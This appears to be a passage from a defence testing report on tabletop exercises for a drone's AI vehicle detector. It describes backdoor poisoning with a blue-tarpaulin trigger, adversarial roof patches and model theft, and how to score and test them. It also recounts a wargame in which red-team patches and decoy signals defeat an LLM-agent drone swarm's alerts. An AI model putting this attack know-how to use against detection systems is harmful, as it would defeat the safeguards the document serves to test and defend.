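Suppose a patch cuts the detector's chance of finding the leader's car from 90% to 30% and has no effect on other vehicles. Performance across all the vehicles that pass the camp in a day barely changes, which suggests a score of 1 or 2, but the detector loses two-thirds of its detections of the leader's car, which suggests a 4. The effect on the mission depends on how many chances the detector gets.

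Say it gets three looks at the car: at the last village, on the mountain road and at the camp gate. If the looks are independent, meaning that a miss at one makes a miss at the next no more likely, the detector fails only when it misses all three times:

- Without the patch, it finds the car at least once with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%.
- With the patch, the probability is 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%.

But the same patch is on the roof at every look. If it defeats the detector at all three places on 70% of visits and at none of them on the other 30%, the probability is only 30%. This could happen if the patch works only in some light and the light stays the same all morning. A test that counted detections in single images would give 30% in both cases. Real patches probably fall in between. Even the 99.9% is optimistic, because a car that the detector misses at the village because of its colour may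 well be missed again at the gate.

The operators are also watching. If *d* is the chance that the detector marks the car in time and *w* is the chance that operators notice an unmarked car, the chance of filming the leader's arrival is:

*d* + (1 − *d*)*w*

With an invented *w* of 25%, this is 99.9% without the patch. With the patch, it is 74% if the looks are independent and 47.5% if they fail together.

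The teams can put these figures in a new column on the impact scale. For the drone, the operational team might score an attack 1 if the chance of filming the leader stays at 95% or more, 2 from 80% to 95%, 3 from 60% to 80%, 4 from 40% to 60%, and 5 below 40%. The patch then scores 3 or 4, and the teams know they disagree about whether the looks fail together.

A partial failure is also easy to count twice. One analyst may treat the patch's unreliability as a lower chance of success, and another may treat it as a smaller loss of function. If both scores reflect it, the patch looks less serious than it is. The teams could prevent this by agreeing on a threshold, such as that the patch "works" if it cuts the detector's chance of finding the car to 30% or less at each look. Likelihood is then the chance that the patch reaches the threshold, and impact is the effect on the mission if it does.

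It also helps to record how sure the analysts are. *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) suggests that each assessor add a confidence level from 0% to 100%, or give a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Otherwise, a score of 2 from an engineer who knows the contractor's server looks the same as a 2 based on a guess about backdoors.

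### Three attacks on the matrix

All the scores below are invented. The identifiers are those from the earlier analysis tables.

| Attack | Cost | Chance of success | Likelihood | Confidence in likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning: deleted labels and a blue tarpaulin (M5A1V1) | High | 15% | 2 | 20% | 5 |
| Evasion: roof patch designed on a public model (M5A2V1) | Very low | 20% | 3 | 40% | 4 |
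| Extraction: model file copied from the contractor (M8A1V1) | Moderate | 30% | 2 | 70% | 3 |

For the poisoning attack, the analysts estimated a 50% chance that the altered labels would get past the program office's sample check, a 60% chance that they would then create a backdoor, and a 50% chance that the tarpaulin would trigger it when seen from the drone's altitude. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance of success. The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker has to break into the contractor's network and needs enough cars with blue tarpaulins in the earlier recordings. If it works, the detector finds only 5% of cars with blue tarpaulins, so the chance of filming the leader falls to 29%.

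The evasion score assumes the worse case, in which the patch defeats all the looks together. The theft's score of 3 comes from the data column and assumes that the model file is controlled but unclassified.

The department bases its risk matrix on one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The theft would normally go on a separate matrix but is included here for comparison.

| Likelihood | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Impact 5 |
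|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| 4 | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| 3 | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate (**evasion**) | High |
| 2 | Very low | Low | Low (**extraction**) | Low | Moderate (**poisoning**) |
| 1 | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

### The case against risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also found that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to decisions that are worse than choosing at random.

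The drone example partly follows this pattern, since the cheap patch does less harm than the expensive backdoor. The matrix rates both as moderate. Bryant's measure, expected mission loss, multiplies an attack's probability of success by the share of mission capability lost. If that share is the drop in the chance of filming the leader, the expected loss is 15% of 71 percentage points, or 10.7 points, for the backdoor and 20% of 52 points, or 10.5, for the patch. These losses are nearly equal, which is consistent with the matrix's equal ratings.

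They agree partly by luck. The likelihood grid gives a high-cost attack a score of 2 whether its chance of success is 10% or 64%, so the expected loss from poisoning could be anywhere from 7 to 46 points without changing poisoning's position on the matrix. An expensive attack may also get a low score even when the exercise assumes an enemy with a nation-state's resources, to whom the expense would hardly matter.

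*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, including the neglect of uncertainty, and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people. A matrix was not always better than plain text, but labels that reflected the uneven steps of a scale did help. The department's delay scale has uneven steps, at 5 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 2.5 hours, so a briefing should print those times along the axis instead of the numbers 1 to 5.

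Defenders of the tabletop exercise can reply that it only ranks candidates for testing. Wiehe and Farnsworth take this view of scoring in general, arguing that numbers help determine relative risk and priorities but not absolute risk. The Department of War also concedes that likelihood can be subjective and tells programs to test the areas of greatest concern to get a more accurate probability. If the matrix puts two attacks in the wrong order but the program tests both, the mistake does little harm.

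It would be a fair reply if every attack went on to a test.

But the program will accept some risks without testing them, and a wrong ranking could decide which ones. Cox's objection is also about ranking itself, so it still applies when the exercise is meant only to rank.

Quantitative scores also have weaknesses. Bryant acknowledges that experts tend to be overconfident and inconsistent when they estimate probabilities, although training can teach about 85% of them to give ranges that, when they are 90% confident, contain the true value about 90% of the time. Bryant's method also still needs trials on real, complex systems. Its main advantage is that testers can compare a set of numerical predictions, such as 15% for one attack and 20% for another, with what happened, whereas no test result can contradict a claim that an attack has a "moderate" chance.

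For the drone, a 90% range might run from 2% to 60% for the poisoning attack and from 5% to 50% for the patch. These ranges overlap too much for any method to rank the two attacks reliably. The program should keep the matrix for its briefings, show the ranges beside it, and not accept a risk based on its position on the matrix when confidence is low.

### Four recommendations

For each attack, the analysts then recommend what the program should do. The Department of War uses four categories, and the detector gives an example of each:

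- **Test.** Testers find out how serious the risk is. The poisoning and evasion attacks belong here, because their impact is high and the analysts have little confidence in their likelihood.
- **Accept or hold.** The program lives with the risk. It might accept an attacker deleting boxes at random from the training images, since the new version would probably fail its 90% test and the unit could keep flying the old one.
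- **Mitigate.** The program makes a specific change. It doesn't need a trial to justify deleting the model file from the maintenance laptops after each update.
- **Analyze further.** Engineers find out more before anyone chooses among the other three. They could start with what the drone does with its storage after a crash.

The department allows programs to accept or hold a risk that is low, unknown or impossible to mitigate. "Unknown" is a worrying reason because so much about attacks on models is unknown. If a program holds a risk for that reason, the analysis table should include a date for reviewing it and the reviewer's name.

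A mitigation can be worth adopting before any testing. Suppose operators start checking the road every few minutes, whether or not there are boxes on the screen, and so notice 60% of unmarked cars instead of 25%. The chance of filming the leader rises from 47.5% to 72% under the patch attack and from 29% to 62% under the poisoning attack. Both impact scores fall to 3. The change would also help against triggers and patches that nobody in the exercise thought of.

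### Turning the scores into tests

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems and live fire testing, which examines how well a weapon survives attack and how lethal it is. The manual concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, as the drone's detector does. Live fire testing of such systems must include data poisoning, evasion and extraction. However, the glossary defines extraction as using AI techniques to retrieve information or features from data, which is an ordinary use of AI, not an attack. A test plan should state that "extraction" means copying the model.

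The manual requires a program's test strategy to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, so the program's 90% figure is recall. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that contain a vehicle. If the detector finds 1,800 of 2,000 vehicles and also draws 450 boxes around sheds and rocks, its recall is 90% and its precision is 80%. Testers need both measures because a developer could make patched cars easier to detect by lowering the score needed to draw a box, which would also give operators more false alarms.

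None of these measures describes the mission, so the tests below count approaches. An approach is one complete drive towards the camp, including all three looks. The detector succeeds if it marks the car in time on at least one look.

| Attack | Test | Measure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Retrain copies of the detector with 50, 200 and 1,000 altered images, five times each | Whether checkers catch the altered labels, and how many approaches by cars with tarpaulins each copy detects | For each number of images, checkers catch the change before training, or every copy detects at least 27 of 30 approaches |
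| Evasion | Fly the drone over cars with the patch, with an ordinary printed sheet and with a bare roof | Approaches detected with each kind of roof | The detector succeeds on at least 27 of 30 approaches with the patch |
| Extraction | Give testers a contractor employee's password and five working days to copy the model file | Whether they obtain a file that runs, and whether anyone notices | The testers obtain no working copy |

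The pass mark of 27 successes out of 30 is based on the mission's requirements. If the operational team needs at least an 80% chance of filming the leader, and operators notice 25% of the cars the detector fails to mark, the detector has to succeed on 73% of approaches, because 73% + (27% × 25%) is about 80%. Requiring only 22 successes out of 30 (73%) would let a worse detector pass by luck. A detector that truly succeeded 73% of the time would reach 27 in only about one in 50 tests.

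A test this strict can fail good detectors. One that truly succeeded on 90% of approaches would pass only 65% of the time, so a program that can fly more than 30 approaches should do so. Counting approaches also avoids guessing how the looks are related, because a requirement for each look would have to be about 36% if the looks were independent and 73% if they failed together.

The poisoning test repeats each retraining because one copy without a backdoor would not prove much. The Department of Defense notes that the same training data can produce different models on different runs. The test may also show that the sample check is too small. If an attacker alters 0.25% of the images, the checkers need a random sample of about 920 to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one altered image.

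Testers can also use the evasion flights to compare a patch made from a stolen file with one made from a public model. The flights would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between the invented success rates of 60% and 20%. To detect a difference of only 10 percentage points, testers would need roughly 300 approaches with each patch, which is realistic only with recorded video.

The drone's developer keeps the test images with the training data, so they also need to be stored elsewhere. The manual also requires testers to have an independent test set that shares no images with the developer's sets and that the developer never sees. This set should include unfamiliar examples, so testers could add cars with tarpaulins, sheets and luggage on their roofs. Under the manual, testers also consider the effects of compressing a model, which is another reason to test the version installed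 on the drone.

Testers should continue a test after the detector misses the car, because the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) calls for them to measure whether a system can detect an attack, contain it and recover within the time the mission allows. For the drone, they could time how long operators take to become suspicious and turn off the boxes, and check whether maintainers can load an older version within the five hours between flights.

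### When retraining reopens the assessment

A passing test result applies only to the version of the detector that the testers flew. In its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI, the Department of Defense warns that it is hard to generalise from particular tests because models are sensitive to small changes in input, depend on their training data in complex ways and change configuration often. The drone's detector changes every quarter, so the next version may be nearly ready by the time the program has finished analysing one exercise.

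The program can't hold a full tabletop exercise four times a year, but it can run a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to see whether a change has made anything worse. The Department of Defense requires test plans to state when and how often developers retrain a model and which regression tests should follow. Program managers must also choose their own criteria for triggering new tests after a system enters service.

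For the drone, every quarterly version should go through the independent test set, the label check and the recorded approaches with patches and tarpaulins. If the results stay above the thresholds and only the images are new, the scores can stand. The analysts should reopen the affected rows if any of the following happens:

- The program changes its labelling contractor, its source of imagery or the way staff draft and check labels.
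- The developer starts from a different public model, changes the architecture or compresses the model differently.
- The drone gets a new camera, or operators begin to rely on the boxes for something else.
- A regression test falls below its threshold, or the detector gets noticeably worse on one kind of vehicle.
- Someone finds altered labels, loses a drone or learns that a copy of the model file has leaked.
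- New research or intelligence makes one of the attacks cheaper or more reliable.

The Department of War suggests one-day "mini" exercises for quick assessments of newly found vulnerabilities, and one of these would be enough to reopen a row after a change of labelling contractor. If the new detector also steers the camera by itself, that changes the operators' role in the mission and most of the impact scores, so the program should plan another full exercise.

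## Who takes part and what they need to know

The Department of War acknowledges that the likelihood scores in the analysis table depend heavily on the opposing force team's expertise. A team of only network specialists could probably score the theft of the contractor's password well, but it would have to guess how likely the backdoor is.

### The teams as the department staffs them

The department recommends an opposing force team of four to eight people with varied experience of offensive and defensive cyber work. Its suggestions include penetration testers (who break into systems with the owner's permission), cyber range staff, electronic warfare testers and cryptography specialists. It calls team lead the most important role in the exercise. The lead must know both attack and defence, have taken part in earlier exercises, and be able to explain an attack in terms an operator would use.

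The operational team includes the people who use, maintain, defend and design the system, and it can also include specialists in subsystems, safety, logistics, anti-tamper and supply chains. The control team needs at least a lead, an experienced facilitator, the leads of the other two teams, and notetakers. An exercise with more than 25 participants should have at least four notetakers.

The opposing force should ideally have experience with the technologies in the system. The department's examples are tactical data links, cloud services, radio and real-time operating systems. By the same logic, a drone with an onboard detector needs someone who understands machine learning, but the department doesn't suggest one for any team. A planner could invite the model's developer as a subsystem specialist, but only if they think of the detector as a subsystem. The department's guidebook on cyber developmental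 testing also has an appendix on staffing, according to a briefing from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre.

### Four people to add

The **model developer** should join the operational team with the other engineers who explain how the system works. For the drone, the developer can describe what changes in the detector each quarter and which earlier versions still exist.

A **data engineer**, who manages the images and labels, should join the same team. The model developer may receive finished label files without knowing who can edit them, so the drone program should invite people from both the labelling contractor and the developer.

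An **adversarial machine-learning specialist**, who studies or carries out attacks on models, should join the opposing force. One specialist can propose enough attacks for an exercise, but the rest of the team may not notice if that person is wrong. A second specialist should review the proposed attacks beforehand.

A **model tester** measures how well models work and where they fail. The department suggests testers for both the opposing force and the control team. This tester fits better on the control team, where they can question both sides' evidence and help turn disputed scores into tests during the analysis. The tester should not work for the company that built the model.

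Planners can use the department's official work roles to request these people. A list from AFCEA (2026), a military communications and electronics association, includes an AI and machine-learning specialist (code 623) and an AI test and evaluation specialist (672). Both are in the data and AI group, but the red team specialist (551) is in a different group, so a planner who asks only for a red team specialist may get someone who has never worked with an AI model.

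A small program can give one person two roles, as the department allows. But the model's developer should not also be the adversarial specialist, who has to look for faults in the developer's work.

### The least each person needs to know

The table gives a suggested minimum for each role.

| Role | What they need to know | Example from the drone exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | What a wrong output looks like, and how to work without the model | A car may have no box. They can turn off the boxes and watch the video unaided. |
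| Maintainers | Which model version is installed and how to replace it | Restarting the computer reloads the same file. |
| Cyber defenders | Which attacks leave no trace on the networks they watch | A roof patch produces no network traffic. |
| Model developer and data engineer | The history of the current version | They can say which images, labels and public model went into it. |
| Opposing force members | What each attack requires, and how well it has worked outside a laboratory | A patch designed on the exact model file needs a theft first. |
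| Opposing force lead | How to explain each attack briefly and tell a test result from a guess | "The detector learned to ignore cars with blue tarpaulins." |
| Control team lead and facilitator | Which disagreements the teams can't settle by talking | Only a trial can show whether the patch works from the drone's height. |
| Intelligence lead | Which suppliers and data sources to ask about | The request names the labelling contractor. |
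| Notetakers | The basic vocabulary, and which assumptions to record | They write down which version of the detector the teams are discussing. |
| Analysts | What each performance figure measures | The 90% figure does not count false alarms. |

Operators have to recognise a wrong output even when the model is confident, such as when it gives a shed a high confidence score. They can zoom in on a suspicious box, but they have nothing to check when the model fails to draw one, so they need to treat a screen without boxes as weak evidence that the road is empty.

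The operational team also needs a realistic plan for working without the detector. Watching the video unaided is a mitigation only if the unit has enough people to do it for 24 hours. If the unit has cut a position because the detector does part of the work, the team should say so before anyone lowers an impact score.

Opposing force members need to know how much experimental results vary. In the trials described earlier, a backdoor triggered by an umbrella nearly always worked in close-range video, while a roof decal never worked within its simulated height range. Someone who had read about only one of these results could badly misjudge the drone's risk. For each attack, the presenter should be able to say what the attacker must obtain and whether anyone has made the attack work on a similar model at a similar distance.

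The machine-learning specialist also needs to understand the mission. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) reports that earlier research found red teams testing generative AI focused too narrowly on the model and neglected the system around it. A specialist on the drone exercise could make the same mistake by discussing pixel patterns at length without asking whether an operator would be looking at the car anyway.

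Notetakers can stop the discussion to ask for missing details, and should do so whenever someone makes a claim about a model. "Patch works, likelihood 3" will be useless after the next quarterly update. A better note would be "Current quarterly version. Attacker has the public starting model, not our file. Camera zoomed out to the whole camp. Success rate is the specialist's guess." For a poisoning attack, the note should also include which batch of labels the attacker can change. Analysts should enter "unknown" where a detail is missing, rather than fill it in from memory weeks later.

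### How much technical detail the room needs

The Department of War advises the opposing force against describing the technical details of attacks to the whole room. Most participants are not technical experts and may find the details distracting, and some specific techniques would raise the classification level of the discussion. Presenters should explain the concept and its intended effect, then ask questions such as "have you ever seen…". Each attack takes up to 20 minutes on average, so there is little time to explain machine learning.

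This is good advice for scoring impact, because operators who are told that the system drew no box around the leader's car can explain what would happen next, whether the cause is a blue tarpaulin or a printed pattern.

It works less well for likelihood and recovery, which the two teams also discuss together. Someone who imagines a backdoor as a kind of virus may suggest restarting the drone, which would not help. Most participants have dealt with passwords, USB drives and suspicious emails, so they can roughly judge whether an ordinary cyberattack is plausible. Fewer can judge this for attacks on models. Those who can't might wrongly believe that an enemy could retrain the detector in flight by driving strange vehicles past it, or dismiss the roof patch because it sounds silly.

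The department expects some operational teams to be dismissive and tells the facilitator or an opposing force member to respond with real-world parallels. Parallels are harder to find for attacks on military AI models because, according to DARPA, nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. The opposing force would have to rely mostly on experiments and explain how their conditions differ from those of the drone's mission.

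Some evidence suggests that non-experts misjudge how well they understand a model. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes a small pilot study for the Defense Department's operational testing office. The researchers built known errors into image classifiers and asked non-experts to choose between the models. Participants chose correctly more often when they saw a matrix of the models' mistakes than when they saw a plot that grouped similar data together. Both displays came with the same performance figures, and participants said they had relied on those figures. The researchers concluded that participants had overestimated their numerical literacy. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that operators learn more from a page of a detector's actual mistakes than from a 90% detection rate.

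Experience with machine learning may not be enough either. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, but found no such link for a machine-learning background. Of the eight respondents who had worked with neural networks, seven knew convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, but only four saw potential security problems in them.

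The survey is too small to support much. The p-values for the two measures of security background were 0.017 and 0.035, compared with 0.056 and 0.101 for machine learning, so the difference between the groups is slight. Kakkad and colleagues ran six such tests, and a standard correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither security result would meet. The survey also measured concern, and a worried participant isn't necessarily good at judging attacks.

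Older studies had similar findings. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites a study of 83 participants that found low security awareness among machine-learning practitioners. Practitioners interviewed in 2019 for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) often did not clearly distinguish ordinary security threats from attacks on models, as Kakkad and colleagues note. Awareness may have improved since then.

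None of these studies tested whether participants with technical knowledge score better in a tabletop exercise. Well-informed participants are more likely to recognise which questions are still open, but even they will not be able to settle all of them. For example, the wargame that Walsh and colleagues ran left questions about an adversarial patch to practical red teaming.

The best compromise is to brief everyone on the basics and leave the details for technical meetings between the opposing force and the engineers. In the main room, presenters could add one sentence on what the attacker changes, when, and what would undo it. That is enough to keep someone from recommending a restart to fix a backdoor, since restarting doesn't remove it.

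### A 45-minute briefing

The department already recommends sending out reading material about a month before the exercise and suggests holding the kickoff two to four weeks ahead. The kickoff would be a good time for this briefing:

1. **How the detector learned (10 minutes).** The presenter can borrow the short explanation of machine learning in the Department of Defense's 2025 AI testing guidebook, then show a few aerial images with their labels and one with a label missing.
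2. **What its mistakes look like (10 minutes).** Operators look at missed vehicles and false alarms from clean images, so that they don't blame every error on an attacker.
3. **Poisoning, evasion and extraction (15 minutes).** For each, the presenter explains what the attacker needs, when the attack happens and what an operator would see.
4. **Questions (10 minutes).** Participants write their answers individually before discussing them.

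These questions would show whether the briefing worked:

| Question | Good answer |
|---|---|
| There are no boxes on the screen. Is the road empty? | Not necessarily. The detector misses one vehicle in ten on clean test images. |
| The detector finds 90% of vehicles. Does each box have a 90% chance of containing one? | We can't tell. The figure does not count false alarms. |
| The new version passed its 90% test. Can it still have a backdoor? | Yes. The test images may not contain the trigger. |
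| Would switching to the other drone remove a backdoor? | No. Both drones carry the same version. |
| Can an enemy retrain the detector in flight by showing it unusual vehicles? | No. Its parameters don't change during the mission. |
| Someone steals the model file tonight. Will the boxes on tonight's video change? | No, but the thief can use the file to prepare a later attack. |
| A patch hid a toy car from a similar detector. Will it hide the leader's car? | Nobody knows without a trial at the right height, angle and zoom. |
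| You stop trusting the boxes. What do you do in the next five minutes? | Operators name the action, the person they would tell and who would watch which part of the camp. |

The questions about retraining in flight and the toy car matter because a briefing could make people more fearful without making them better informed. Someone who answered "yes, that's a threat" to everything would do well on a quiz that covered only real attacks, and then accept impossible ones during the exercise. If more than one person in five gets a question wrong, the facilitator should explain that point again before the exercise.

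The program could also check whether the briefing improves people's scores. Half the participants would privately rate the likelihood of six attacks before the briefing, and the other half would do so afterwards. Two of the six attacks would be ones that cannot work. The ratings would take a few minutes and provide some evidence for planning later exercises.

### Existing training

The Department of War recommends that the exercise's lead and other key people attend its virtual workshop, CYB 5630V, to learn the method. NICCS, a US government website on cyber careers and training, describes a cyber tabletop workshop in which students learn to think like a hacker, map the ways into a system, and brief leaders on the risks. The description does not mention AI, but the provider offers to tailor the workshop to a customer's needs, so a program could ask for a practice scenario that includes an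 AI model.

In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a June presentation on the department's AI testing guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) said that AI "will change the knowledge and actions of testers". They planned a second edition of the guidebook and wanted to hear from people who work on test ranges. Freeman and colleagues recommend teaching basic security to machine-learning engineers and data scientists, and teaching cybersecurity staff about attacks on models.

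Opposing force members would probably learn more from attacking a small model than from slides. Kakkad and colleagues built two capture-the-flag challenges (games in which players solve security problems) to teach data poisoning. In one, players influenced a chatbot's training data by chatting with it. A survey of university students suggested that the challenges made them more interested in the subject, but that doesn't show they became more skilled.

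A drone version could take half a day. Team members would delete some labels from a public set of aerial images, retrain a small detector on the altered set and see whether it misses the chosen vehicles. They could then print an adversarial patch and move the camera back until the patch stops working. They would at least learn that both attacks can fail.

### Specialists without clearances

Every participant must have the right security clearance. The Department of War notes that holding the exercise at the Secret level, even if the engineering documents are unclassified, protects information about possible vulnerabilities while their sensitivity is uncertain. It also tells planners to consider whether this will exclude essential people. Someone who can attack models, understands weapons and has a clearance is probably hard to find, especially as much of the expertise is in universities and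 companies that do no classified work.

The department suggests recruiting professors or graduate students from military postgraduate schools, war colleges and research universities if they have relevant cyber certifications. Planners should accept published work on attacking models in place of a certification. They can also schedule attacks for when the relevant expert is available. At 20 minutes per attack, a cleared specialist could help with 12 attacks on the detector in four hours.

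Uncleared specialists can still help before the exercise. The control team could ask them about an invented detector, using public images and no details of the real mission. The security lead should approve the questions first, because questions that look harmless individually could together reveal a weakness. The cleared team would then decide which answers apply to the drone.

It may be quicker to teach the basics of machine learning to a penetration tester who has a security clearance than to get a machine learning researcher cleared. The tester could then present the attacks, but a specialist should check any estimate of how well the attacks would work.

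### When a contractor defends its own model

The people who know most about the detector work for companies that could lose money or reputation if the exercise goes badly. The developer might insist that a patch could never work, and the labelling contractor might overstate how strict its checks are. But their claims could also be right, since they may know about a safeguard that an outsider doesn't.

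The department says a common problem in these exercises is engineers who insist that a design is invulnerable. It suggests involving the program's leaders and asking "What would happen if…" instead of announcing that an attack is destroying the system. Its sample ground rules include non-attribution and non-retribution, which may make it easier for a contractor's employee to admit a weakness, such as that nobody checks the labels at weekends.

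Contractors have a conflict of interest, so they should supply facts about the model while the opposing force lead scores likelihood with help from the independent specialist. The control team should ask contractors for records where they exist, such as the log of label changes, and mark claims without records as "contractor's statement, not checked" in the analysis table. It should treat the specialist's claims the same way, because someone who attacks models for a living may overestimate how often attacks succeed.

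The program may need to use its contract to obtain those records, as with the training data. Jordan and Sparrow note that it also has to contract for the developer's intellectual property. A nondisclosure agreement protects what a contractor shares but does not require it to share anything.

The specialist may also be outnumbered. The department wants participants to hear all minority views, but it also offers a rule for moving on when one dominates the discussion. If the only person who understands backdoors keeps objecting to a low score, the facilitator could easily mistake this for a personal fixation. The notetakers should record the objection and its reasons so that the analysts can return to it.

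### Using language models to propose attacks

A language model could give a small opposing force more ideas to start from. The team would give the model the system brief, the extra page about the detector and the ATLAS catalogue, then ask it for attacks in the format of the analysis table. The model could also adapt attacks from earlier exercises. The Department of War says facilitators can import its planned library of past attacks into its free exercise software.

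Discussing thirty extra attacks at 20 minutes each would take ten hours, so the opposing force should remove duplicates and impossible attacks before the exercise. This again requires someone who understands machine learning. A well-written proposal can hide a bad assumption, such as that the attacker can access the drone's parameters while it is in flight. For every proposal it keeps, the team should find the source of each technical claim and write down what the attacker needs.

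Team members should write their own list first so that the language model's suggestions don't narrow their thinking. The model needs to be approved for the classification level of the material, because pasting the drone's system brief into a public chatbot would give away the information that the exercise is meant to protect.

A program can test whether the language model's help is worthwhile by mixing the two sets of proposals and hiding which came from the model. After the analysis, it would count how many from each set the teams judged plausible, how many led to a test or a mitigation, and how many the other set had missed. It could also leave the labelling contractor out of the model's brief and check whether the output includes a question about where the labels come from.

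## What trial exercises have shown

There appears to be no public account of a cyber tabletop exercise on an AI-enabled weapon. Programs may well have held some, since Defense Department policy requires a collaborative wargame for every system, but the results are usually too sensitive to publish. The closest public substitute is a wargame that Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that the department funds, presented in March 2026.

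### A drone swarm and two teams

In the scenario, one operator supervises a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a friendly base. The operator tells a language-model agent what to watch for, and the agent turns the request into mission commands. Each drone has a flight control system that steers it. A vision model looks for people and objects in the sensor data, and the agent alerts the operator to anything suspicious. The AI therefore has more control than in the surveillance drone example, where the detector only draws boxes and people decide where to point the camera.

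A blue team of defenders tried to anticipate attacks and choose mitigations. A red team of attackers, who had incomplete knowledge of the system, tried to design attacks that would get past those mitigations. Both teams used STPA-Sec, a method that starts from the harm an attack could do rather than from how an attacker might get in.

### Working back from a loss

STPA-Sec is the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use to find how a complex system can become unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its basis as a map of the controllers in a system and the processes they control. A webcast notice from the Software Engineering Institute (2026) says that systems fail through design flaws and unsafe interactions as well as broken components. Walsh and colleagues write that accidents and attacks arise from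 the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one fix may prevent both.

Analysts begin with a loss they want to prevent. They then identify the hazards that could lead to it, the unsafe control actions that could create each hazard, and the attacks that could cause those actions. An unsafe control action is a command or response that does harm in the circumstances, including one that a controller gives too late or not at all. The table applies these steps to both missions.

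| Step | Drone swarm | Example surveillance drone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The base's defence fails. | The unit gets no useful video of the leader. |
| Hazard | The system does not detect enemy activity. | The leader is in view of the drone while the camera points elsewhere. |
| Unsafe control action | A drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present. | Operators keep the camera on another part of the camp as the car arrives. |
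| Attack | Intruders wear patterns that hide them from the vision model. | The driver sticks a printed pattern to the car's roof. |

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) calls this approach strategy and contrasts it with tactics, which put the threat first and rely on technical controls. A cyber tabletop exercise uses some of both, because participants discuss damage to the mission but the analysis table has a separate tab for access. The roof patch didn't fit that tab, but in STPA-Sec it is one more cause of an unsafe control action.

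The red team had to modify the method because it didn't have the blue team's design. It used a technique called Poh's method to work out what any such system would have to do, and identified five responsibilities: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles, turning the plan into actions, keeping the drone stable on its route, and recognising things to report. The blue team's system had all five.

The teams also identified the same four losses, though the blue team listed loss of life first and the red team listed loss of sensitive information first. They identified mostly the same hazards, but the blue team missed the possibility that a drone becomes uncontrollable. An opposing force could try the same exercise before reading a program's system brief, and might find hazards that the engineers left out.

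### Three ways to prevent an alert

Walsh and colleagues describe three of red's attacks in detail. All were meant to keep the swarm from raising an alert about an intruder.

In the first attack, intruders disguise themselves as friendly troops, because a system guarding a friendly base must not raise an alert for its own side. Blue had planned to identify friendly forces with AprilTags, printed patterns that a camera can read, much like simple QR codes, so the attack failed. But anyone with a clear photograph of an AprilTag can print a copy, and Walsh and colleagues do not say whether red could have done this in response. In a cyber tabletop, the opposing force should be able to propose the copied tag as a new variant before the teams score the disguise as harmless.

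In the second, intruders wear adversarial patches. The blue team considered training the vision model on images with such patches and processing the camera images to weaken the patches' patterns. The teams could not tell whether either defence would work, and the recorded outcome is that the attack needs practical red teaming. That is reasonable, because results varied widely in the evasion trials described earlier.

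The third and simplest attack succeeded. When a drone detects something ambiguous, it automatically leaves its planned route to investigate. Red proposed creating ambiguous signals in one place to draw the drone away from the real threat, and Blue had no mitigation for this.

The teams could judge this attack by talking because it depends mainly on the designers' rule that the drone should go and look at anything it is unsure about. They didn't need to know how the vision model would respond to an unusual pattern. A flight might still have shown that the drone came back quickly or that another drone covered the gap. Blue could have limited how far a drone may stray, or required a second drone to take over the route before the first one leaves it.

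In the example mission, the enemy could mount a similar attack by driving several trucks to the far side of the camp just before the leader arrives. The detector would probably mark most of them, and the operators might watch them instead of the gate. The detector's output would be correct, so this is not evasion, and a more accurate detector would make the decoys more effective. *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec* (2025), a talk listed by BSides Las Vegas, says that AI systems can "fail dangerously without ever 'breaking.'" The opposing force could add the decoys to the analysis table and ask operators what they would do if six boxes appeared at once.

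### Counting the 21 attacks

The red team proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the blue team's system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21. Ten attacks succeeded at least partly, apparently three fully and seven in part, and the rest failed.

These numbers are less certain than they look. The successes, partial successes and failures account for all 21 attacks, so the adversarial patch must be in one of those groups even though its outcome was undecided. Depending on which group it is in and how the patch would perform in a trial, the number of attacks that succeeded at least partly could be from nine to 11.

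Walsh and colleagues give only the totals, so we can't tell how many of the ten successes were among the 11 attacks that blue hadn't anticipated. If anticipating an attack made no difference, we would expect about five. A much higher number would suggest that blue's preparation had helped.

They conclude that STPA-Sec enables blue teams to anticipate attacks and develop mitigations. The blue team anticipated ten attacks, but there was no second blue team using an ordinary checklist, so we can't tell whether the method made the difference. They also conclude that it steers red teams towards a broader view of the system. The red team's list is broad, but people with experience of drones might have produced a similar one without STPA-Sec.

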